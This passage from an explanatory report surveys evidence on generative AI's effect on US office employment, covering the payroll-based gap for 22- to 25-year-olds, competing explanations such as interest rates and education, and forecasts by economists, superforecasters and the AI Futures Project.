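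The spread of computers is the best argument that office work can absorb a broad shock. Maksymov points out, in the argument Klein quotes, that employment grew faster in the major occupational groups that adopted computers heavily than in those that did not. Computers reached nearly every office within about 20 years, so they changed many occupations at once. But they did only work that programmers could reduce to rules, and the jobs that grew consisted largely of judgment and writing, which AI can now do in part.

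New kinds of work also helped. About 60% of workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to David Autor and colleagues, who tracked the job titles that the Census Bureau added to its lists each decade. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared mostly in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then it has appeared mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in poorly paid services. They also found that new work appears more slowly in an occupation when inventions automate its tasks, and faster when inventions add to what its workers can produce. So a bookkeeper displaced today is less likely than an operator in 1930 to find a new kind of job at her own level of pay and training.

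Klein follows the economist Alex Imas in expecting more jobs in which customers want a person, such as tutoring and therapy, because people spend more on human contact as they get richer. He points out that home espresso machines have not stopped the number of baristas from growing. Displaced office workers could move into such jobs, although a barista earns much less than most of them do now. Klein's bigger worry is that AI will displace only a moderate number of people. He thinks that if 80 million people lost their jobs, the country would have to rebuild its economy around them, but if 8 million did, it might offer them a few months of unemployment insurance and some retraining, and then mostly ignore them.

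## Employment records since ChatGPT

To measure AI's effect on office work in general, economists compare hundreds of occupations using payroll files, government surveys and unemployment claims from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. So far these records show no general loss of jobs, but young people are getting fewer jobs in the occupations where AI can do the most. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

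### Comparing more and less exposed jobs

Most of the studies rank occupations by exposure to AI and check whether employment, hiring or unemployment changed more in the exposed ones after late 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened without AI. If jobs for claims clerks fall by 8% and jobs for roofers by 3%, the five-point difference is the possible effect of AI, because a weak economy would presumably have hurt both.

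The main weakness of comparing exposed occupations with others is that they differ in much more than their exposure to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory found that just before ChatGPT came out, the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure earned 47% more than workers with none and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Anything else that hurt well-educated office workers after 2022 would look like an effect of AI.

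The comparison also measures only how far employment in the two groups diverged, and people can move between the groups. Suppose there are 100 exposed jobs and 100 less exposed ones, and AI leads employers to cut ten of the exposed jobs. If all ten people find work in the less exposed group, the counts become 90 and 110. The exposed group is then 18% smaller than the other, although everyone still has a job.

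Researchers also measure exposure differently, some with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and others with observed exposure. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75% of their tasks, and data entry keyers reach 67%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

Exposure scores like these don't change when employers change the jobs. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to read 9.4 million American job ads from January 2021 to June 2025. The share of advertised tasks that AI could speed up fell during 2023 and only partly recovered. Since the third quarter of 2023, about 52% of the decline has come from employers advertising fewer exposed jobs, and 39.5% from employers rewriting the jobs they still offer. An accountant hired in 2025 may therefore be less exposed than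 the score for accountants suggests. Dominski and Lee (2025) updated the scores as AI models improved, and linked rising exposure to lower employment in occupations that require a lot of reasoning.

### The gap among young workers

Much of the debate is about *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and sorts occupations into fifths by the Eloundou ratings.

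Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had also grown by 10%, it would have had 110 workers for every 100 it started with. It had 89, or 19% fewer. Older workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

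The gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later, a smaller increase than the headlines suggest. The first version of the study reported 13% and a later one 16%, but those figures included statistical adjustments that the 15% and 19% do not. At that rate, the gap would reach about 36% by May 2030, which would be very bad for graduates but well short of the half of entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei said AI could wipe out by then.

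The number of jobs is also small. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, 22- to 25-year-olds made up 7.4% of the employees at these firms in November 2022. About 57% of them, or roughly 4% of all employees, worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A shortfall of 21 workers for every 100 in that group comes to about 0.9% of the firms' jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, because employers hired more young people for less exposed work. Among home health aides, for example, the youngest group grew fastest.

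The dashboard shows young women doing worse than young men. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 4.5% a year since ChatGPT came out, against 2.5% for men that age. Most of the difference comes from the jobs women do, since 44% of women in the sample work in the most exposed fifth, compared with 32% of men.

The type of AI use seems to matter as much as the amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by how people use Claude in them. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of additional automation, where people hand whole tasks to the chatbot, and this effect shrank steadily with age. Augmentation, where people use it to help with their own work, had no clear effect on the young and was associated with slightly higher employment for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this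 their most direct evidence that AI is involved, because it isn't obvious why high interest rates, for example, would hurt young people only in the jobs with more automation. Their explanation is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job.

Pay has hardly responded. Base salaries moved similarly in more and less exposed jobs, for young and old workers alike. The records leave out bonuses, shares and overtime, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs, so they could miss some adjustment. But the result fits the assumption in the model by Korinek and colleagues that pay adjusts slowly and employment falls in the meantime.

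### Whether the gap exists outside one company's records

ADP's clients are larger than the average American employer, few have under ten employees, and their staff work in more exposed occupations. The sample also follows the same firms for five years, so it leaves out every firm that closed, which is one reason employment in it grew faster than in national statistics. The finding that exposed jobs are still growing is therefore probably too optimistic for the country as a whole.

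Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 13% behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll records. In the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey, the gap was only 2%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of their revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent Census revisions. They also acknowledge that their estimates became more sensitive to technical choices once they allowed for overall hiring changes at each firm.

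*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares workers aged 22 to 25 with workers aged 30 to 49 in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Until June 2025, younger workers' employment in exposed occupations had fallen only about 2% relative to the older group's. Between July 2025 and September 2026 the difference was about 12%, with a confidence interval from roughly 2% to 21%. The difference arose because young people's employment in exposed occupations stayed flat while employment in the other groups grew. The share of all 22- to 25-year-olds with a job was 72.3% in the ten months before ChatGPT came out and 72.0% in the latest period.

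The survey probably can't settle the timing. It covers too few young people to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 11% in the earlier period, so it could easily have missed a real gap of 8% in 2024. The 12% figure is also fragile. It shrank to 2% and was no longer statistically clear when Meng and Chen counted every combination of occupation, state and month equally instead of adding up national totals.

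Government records on employers give stronger support. *You're Not Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, uses the bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count jobs and hires by industry and state. Meng and Chen quote its main result, a 12.4% decline in employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries up to the second quarter of 2025. Their analysis of the same source, extended to the end of 2025, finds that employment of young workers in exposed industries fell about 16% relative to workers aged 35 to 44 and to other industries. This result holds under equal counting, which nearly eliminated the survey's result.

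These studies all rely on exposure and do not observe whether an employer uses AI. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger came closer by using résumés and job postings to follow individual firms. They found that firms that had adopted generative AI slowed their hiring of junior staff, but adopters differ from other firms in ways that résumés do not show. Meng and Chen also cite research with a different result, in which firms that adopted Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

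Young workers in jobs exposed to AI have very likely fallen behind, though by less in the whole economy than among ADP's clients.

### A million and a half missing jobs

The largest figure in the debate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US in November 2026, which puts American white-collar employment, counting workers of all ages, 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, against the 33.4 million it would have reached if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the missing workers were never hired.

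A shortfall of 1.5 million is 4.5% of the expected total. The report's count of white-collar jobs covers less than a third of the 102 million knowledge workers on the broad definition, so the percentage can't be applied to the whole group. The size of the shortfall also depends on the trend line. If growth would have slowed anyway, for instance because a large generation is retiring, fewer jobs are missing. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on any trend, but it is counted from April 2023, after a boom in office hiring, and counting from a peak always produces a fall. The report also lists high interest rates and the end of the boom as other possible causes.

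The report has a more specific piece of evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job ads aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. That is a smaller effect than the payroll gap, and in the same direction. (RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, prepares workers for changes that AI may bring. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation among its backers.)

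Industries exposed to AI may still gain jobs overall. In a study by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis using US data through 2024, employment grew more in sectors with higher exposure, according to a summary by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). AI may have helped firms in those sectors win customers, or the sectors may have been growing anyway.

### Unemployment has hardly moved

The official unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment (Fortune, 2026). A national rate could hide higher unemployment in one group, so several researchers have looked separately at workers exposed to AI.

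SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* compares the fifth of workers most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Since 2022, unemployment has risen slightly less in the most exposed group (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed (0.85 points).

Massenkoff and McCrory reached the same conclusion using observed exposure, comparing the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who score zero. Their method should detect a rise of about one percentage point in the top quarter's unemployment rate relative to the other group's. If employers had laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, unemployment in the top quarter would have risen from 3% to 43%, and the national rate from 4% to 13%. Even a white-collar version of the 2007–09 recession, which would double the top quarter's rate from 3% to 6%, would be clearly detectable.

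This is strong evidence that AI had not put large numbers of experienced office workers out of work by March 2026, when the study came out. It is much weaker evidence about small effects. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), a second paper by Meng and Chen, examines how large an effect such results leave possible.

In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale also looked for a general upheaval by checking whether people were changing occupations unusually fast. It reasoned that any important restructuring by AI should change the mix of jobs Americans hold, for example by leaving fewer paralegals and more electricians. According to Massenkoff and McCrory's summary, the changes had been unremarkable. The test would miss cuts to beginners' pay or hiring that didn't much change the overall mix.

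Unemployment should rise first among recent graduates, but their figures are harder to interpret. According to SIEPR, 5.6% of new graduates were unemployed in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points from three years earlier. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the following summer, when the class of 2026 was looking for work. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had left school and whose highest degree was a bachelor's. Unemployment in this group is nearly two points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 only with earlier summers.

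Fairlie and Wu found no spike in new graduates' unemployment, and no statistically significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but had not looked for one in the past four weeks, whom the official rate leaves out, raised the rate by nearly two points but did not change the result. They did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and whether an occupation's work can be done from home. Because the survey reaches few new graduates in any month, their unemployment could still have risen moderately without the rise being statistically significant.

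The best evidence on people known to use AI comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to government records of jobs and pay. SIEPR reports that in their first results, workers spent their time differently, but their employment, hours and earnings did not change. In the second round, published in 2026, nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbot use used them. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, note that there was still no measurable effect on earnings, and that chatbot users had already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT existed. Young Danes also did not fare worse in workplaces that adopted AI.

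The Danish result weakens the case that chatbots caused the American gap, since young workers in Denmark had the same chatbots. It is weaker evidence about agents that finish a task alone, because the surveys asked about chatbots. Danish employers also face different rules and economic conditions, so they could respond differently to the same technology.

### Why hiring would fall first

Slower hiring may explain how young workers can fall 19% behind while no measure of unemployment moves. Dismissing people is expensive and unpleasant, and a manager who isn't sure what AI will be able to do next year can leave a vacancy open and wait. Fairlie and Wu cite earlier research showing that firms may respond to new technology by hiring less before they lay anyone off.

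A small cut in graduate hiring can sharply reduce a firm's number of young employees while barely changing its total headcount. For example, if a firm with 200 employees hires five graduates a year at age 22 and none leave before 26, it always has 20 employees aged 22 to 25. If it then hires only four a year, after four years it has 16 employees in that age group, 20% fewer, and 196 in total, 2% fewer, without dismissing anyone.

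Those four may never appear in unemployment statistics for exposed occupations. The survey records an unemployed person's last job, so someone who has never had one has no occupation to report. Many will not be unemployed at all, because they took a different job, stayed in the one they had as students or went back to school. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 start a new job. About 2% start one in the less exposed occupations each month, and that rate has not changed. In the most exposed occupations, the monthly rate fell by about half a percentage point from 2024 on. Over the whole period since ChatGPT came out, it was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such drop.

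Payroll records show the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer people have been leaving or losing jobs since 2022, in both more and less exposed occupations. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations, so dismissals cannot explain the gap. When few people quit and few firms hire, newcomers suffer most because they don't already have jobs.

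How much of the gap comes from hiring, however, depends on what counts as a hire, because some people start a job and leave it within the same quarter. Meng and Chen show that if these people count as both hires and departures, fewer hires account for only about a fifth of young workers' relative loss in the Census records, and departures for the rest. If only people still employed at the end of the quarter count as hires, fewer hires account for over 60% of the same total loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention suggestive evidence that exposed workers with college degrees in California lost their jobs more often.

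If a lasting fall in hiring is the cause, the decline in employment should slowly spread to older groups as the smaller cohorts age. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to 34. This could be the result of those cohorts aging, or AI may have begun to affect more experienced workers. Only records that follow individuals from job to job could distinguish the two explanations.

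### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

The most common rival explanation is higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic, especially technology companies, had to cut back, and entry-level jobs in exposed occupations were easy to cut. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet make this case in *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, and call the diagnosis that AI is responsible "flawed".

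Frank and colleagues provide the best evidence for it. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from every state, from January 2015 to October 2025, to estimate how likely workers in each of 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits. Office workers are normally much less likely to claim than construction workers, for example. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then leveled off, closely tracking the Federal Reserve's interest rate. A comparison that ignores interest rates shows a large effect of exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release, but the effect vanishes once Frank and colleagues account for rates.

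They also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the difference opened months or even a year before ChatGPT. Moreover, graduates whose courses had covered more of the material language models can handle found their first job faster after ChatGPT than other graduates did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made their education worthless. (These searches exclude anyone who found no job within three years.)

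Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. Comparing occupations with similar sensitivity doesn't change the gap, which kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked and begun to fall. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity is based on interest rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected producers of goods, so it may miss what happened in offices in 2022.

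The two sides disagree less than it seems. The payroll study is about people employers did not hire, while unemployment claims come almost entirely from people who lost a job. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a February 2026 update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that with the broadest controls, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier part. The lab also notes that some of the decline Tucker found may predate ChatGPT. Interest rates are a good explanation for 2022 and 2023 but a poor one for the widening since mid-2025. The LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024, so they don't cover that period.

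In the payroll records, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, during the pandemic hiring boom. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had undone the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came after that. Leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the result, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller, so the end of the technology boom cannot be the main reason for the fall.

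### Education and remote work

Accounting for education weakens the AI explanation far more. The table gives the payroll study's estimates of how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen behind that in the least exposed fifth by June 2026, after allowing for other differences between occupations. These estimates compare only the top and bottom fifths, so they are not the same measure as the 19%.

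| What the comparison allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18% | −19% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% | −17% |
| Remote work | −15% | −19% |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9% (weak evidence) | −6% (not statistically clear) |
| All three | −8% (not statistically clear) | −5% (not statistically clear) |

Half or more of the gap disappears when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic, and the harm may be wrongly attributed to AI because graduates work in exposed jobs. Alternatively, AI may hurt graduates in particular because language models are good at what colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect that the study is trying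 to measure.

The data cannot fully separate the effect of AI from that of trouble with college education, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates. But the pattern in jobs with few graduates points to AI as a cause. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the split extends to workers up to 30. Trouble with college education could hardly have caused that. In occupations where most workers are graduates, young people's employment declined whether or not the work was highly exposed, which AI exposure alone does not explain. AI probably accounts for some of the gap between the 5% and the 19%, but nobody has shown how much.

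Remote work is a more recently proposed explanation. Beginners learn less from colleagues who are at home, so employers that went remote may have begun to prefer experienced workers. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job postings, and found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied the method as closely as they could with payroll records, the link remained. They attribute the different results to the data. Remote work and AI may both have had an effect, since firms that went remote were also quicker to adopt AI.

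### Earlier recessions

Young office workers had also fallen behind like this before ChatGPT. Meng and Chen applied today's AI exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Using Census Bureau employer records for 21 states, they compared how employment had changed for workers aged 22 to 24 and workers aged 35 to 44 about three years after each recession began.

| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Late 2021–22 to end of 2025 |
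|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% (not statistically clear) |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra loss for the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The extra loss of beginners' jobs in industries exposed to AI is nearly the same in all three periods. In 2001 these were just industries with a lot of office work, so something about office work makes beginners' jobs vulnerable whenever employers grow cautious. A gap of about this size therefore doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

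Unlike the earlier periods, the recent one has had no such recession. Exposed industries also shed older workers in the earlier periods, but this time they kept them. Meng and Chen checked 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession, and in nearly all of them the extra change for the young was between −8% and +9%. The recent loss is far outside that range. It is less unusual when they compare exposed industries only with others in the same broad sector, where about one in eight random selections of industries produces a loss as large.

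Young people in exposed industries have had roughly the setback that a recession brings, even with unemployment near 4%. Employers' expectations that AI will take over junior work could have caused this, and so could a long hiring freeze in which companies kept the staff they hired during the boom and added few others. If a freeze is the cause, young workers' employment in exposed jobs should recover faster than everyone else's once companies run short of people, whereas an AI effect should keep growing as the models improve.

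## What economists and forecasters expect

Forecasts for 2030 or 2050 have to rely on models and judgment, because employment records cannot show what will happen once AI is much better than it is now. Experts can weigh things that models leave out, such as how courts and voters will react. But they tend to expect the future to resemble the past, and two experts who give the same answer may have understood the question differently.

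### The median economist's path to 2050

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy, mostly in forecasting tournaments about world events. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts were paid by the hour, so the answers probably reflect more thought than those in an ordinary poll.

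Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each would come closest to the truth. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of one-day freelance jobs | Almost all five-day freelance jobs | Better than every freelancer |
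| Other mental work | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs that quickly improve solar cells | Better than all paralegals, clerks and customer service agents |
| Physical work | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | Washes dishes as fast as people | Helps in any home or factory |
| Probability, economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Probability, superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
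| Probability, public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The AI specialists put the combined probability of moderate or rapid progress at 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. The descriptions of progress cover only what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that laws, habits and technical problems could delay its use.

Respondents then forecast the US economy, both overall and for each scenario. The main measure was the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

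| Median economist's forecast | Starting point | 2030 | 2050 | 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force participation | 62.6% (2025) | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4.2% (June 2026) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| White-collar share of the labor force | 20.4% (2025) | 21.0% | 22.0% | About 20% |
| Work hours using generative AI | 3.4% (2024) | 10.1% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

Labor force participation would fall somewhat without AI because the population is aging, so Karger and colleagues estimate AI's effect by comparing scenarios. If AI progress is slow, economists expect participation to fall 2.8 points, from 62% in February 2026 to 59.2% in 2050. If progress is rapid, they expect it to fall 7 points. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. The same subtraction for the economists'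 overall forecast gives only 0.9 points, or about 2.4 million people.

The slow scenario is a doubtful measure of aging's effect, though. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Congressional Budget Office projects participation of 62.2% in 2050, almost the same as now. If that is right, aging explains very little of the decline, and the economists either expect AI to reduce participation more than the subtraction suggests or are extending the downward trend of the past two decades.

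If most knowledge workers were out of work, that would be about 51 million people, and even the rapid scenario falls far short of that. Its 55% participation and 6% unemployment would leave 51.7% of adults in work, compared with 56.2% under slow progress. The difference is about 12 million people, roughly a quarter of the 51 million even if all of them were knowledge workers. Economists also expect the white-collar share of the labor force (business and analytical jobs, a smaller group than knowledge workers on either definition) to hold up in a world where AI is better than every paralegal. Superforecasters are more pessimistic and expect that share to be 16%. Combined with their participation forecast of 54.6%, that would mean about a third fewer white-collar jobs per adult than in 2025.

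The economists gave some chance to a worse outcome. Participation would have to fall to about 40% for 51 million more people to leave the labor force than with slow progress. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance of a rate below 45.5%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for that scenario, about 14% of the probability lay below 45%. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 2% chance of both rapid progress and participation below 45%.

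These forecasts may be too mild. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled answers toward past trends. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had invited. The forecasts also predate the models of late 2026. METR put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week, while the slow scenario has AI doing half of one-day freelance software jobs in 2030. The tasks differ, but at least for software the slow scenario already looks dated. However, raising the odds of rapid progress may not change the economic forecasts much. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

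### What the economists disagree about

An economist could expect few job losses because she doubts that powerful AI will arrive, or because she thinks the economy will absorb it. Karger and colleagues measured how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the spread of forecasts. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about what would happen in a given AI scenario accounts for about 40% of the spread, while disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for 0.2%. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people differed mainly about how fast AI would improve.

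The 0.2% is not very surprising. If one economist gives rapid progress a 5% chance, another gives it 25%, and both think it would lower participation by 4 points, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.8 points. Disagreement about the odds would matter much more if they thought rapid progress would halve employment. Two people may also have imagined different AI capabilities when they read "rapid", so some of their disagreement about the economy may be about AI.

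Economists who expect the economy to absorb powerful AI mostly point to history. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably, and a shortage of power plants or chips could slow AI down too. But unlike those technologies, AI may be able to do some of the work of learning how to use it, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records.

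### Unemployment or fewer people working

Answers from a second panel depended heavily on the question. In May 2026, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked prominent US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries within ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports the results, weighted by each economist's confidence. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. But more than half agreed that AI would hurt the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers, and 13% disagreed.

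Some panelists who commented on the Clark Center's page thought unemployment was the wrong measure. Erik Hurst wrote that labor-displacing technologies have historically lowered labor-force participation instead of raising unemployment, and James Stock also thought workers whose skills became obsolete were more likely to leave the labor force. José Scheinkman expected unemployment to rise in countries with rigid wages, and wages to stagnate or fall elsewhere. His view fits the model by Korinek and colleagues, in which job losses depend largely on how quickly pay adjusts.

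Economists who agree that AI will reduce the number of jobs may expect very different outcomes, which a count of their answers does not show. The *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 economists in June 2026 about AI's effect on the number of jobs. Five expected a net loss, eight no change and two a net gain. One of the five was Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study of young workers. He explains in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that he was thinking about 50 years ahead and expected people to work less because they would be rich enough not to need a job. He also expected less demand for white-collar work, but he did not predict mass layoffs.

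### Economists who changed their minds

Economists have been taking AI's threat to jobs more seriously, though mostly as a future possibility. *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026), a reprint of an April *New York Times* article, gives several examples. One is Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, who was skeptical when ChatGPT came out. He changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that worked through problems step by step before answering, and came to think that AI might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. He expects new roles to appear in time if the change is slow, but he is much less sure if it is fast.

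Molly Kinder, who studies AI at Brookings, changed her mind in early 2026 after trying Claude Code and other agents. She found she no longer needed to hire students or recent graduates for basic research. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania said that AI had not yet hit the labor market but that he thought it would.

These people changed their minds mostly because of what AI could do, and none of them cited a rise in joblessness. AI's new abilities are a sensible reason to revise a forecast about ability but a weaker reason to revise one about employment, because the same tools could let Kinder's team do more research with the same budget.

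### AI that could do all office work before 2028

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress in AI itself than the economists do. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and so able to automate all white-collar work. The economists had given a 14% chance to a less extreme world by the end of 2030.

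The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extrapolated the trend in several ways, and in most of them AI replaces the best human AI researchers between February 2027 and mid-2028. They expect progress to speed up further after that.

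Much depends on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The most aggressive version of the group's model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November at under 4%. Either the model was wrong, as the group thinks, or the estimate is too high.

The forecast also covers only what AI will be able to do. If it came true, AI would meet the first condition for mass joblessness in office work, but the others, such as adoption, would still have to hold. Lifland and colleagues do not say in the forecast how many people would lose their jobs, or when.

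### Disruption without lasting mass unemployment

Labor economist Guy Berger (2026) takes the opposite view in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. He is reasonably confident that AI won't cause unemployment as bad as in 2009–13 for longer than it lasted then. But he expects a great deal of disruption, often with falling pay, and more of it from changes within jobs than from moves between them. He imagines many transitions spread over years or decades, some of them fast for the people involved.

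Berger writes that people who predict both very fast growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what all the extra output would be for. The extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues offers a partial answer, since all of its extra income goes to owners of capital, who could invest it in more machines. Still, many predictions leave this question unanswered. Berger also warns readers not to trust confident predictions, including his own.

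Goldman Sachs expects more job losses than Berger seems to, but later. The bank says AI could displace one in 11 workers, or about 15 million people, though many of them would find other jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In the same article, Lichtenberg reports that the bank's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for recessions to make automation layoffs. By November the bank was calling the layoff wave delayed and expected another year of little hiring and little firing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

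Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports on a survey of macroeconomists published on November 30. Their most common forecast was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, and they thought the most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending. Such a recession would push companies to cut staff just as money for building AI dried up.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of what AI can do have missed in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Other forecasts have been too cautious. According to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a prediction about time horizons made for the year in mid-January already looked clearly too low by early March. Surveys of AI researchers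 are weak evidence about any particular date because the answers can shift by decades within a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year, and their date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

The best-known forecast about jobs is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgments to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on how much each required dexterity, creativity and social skill. High risk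 meant a probability above 70%.

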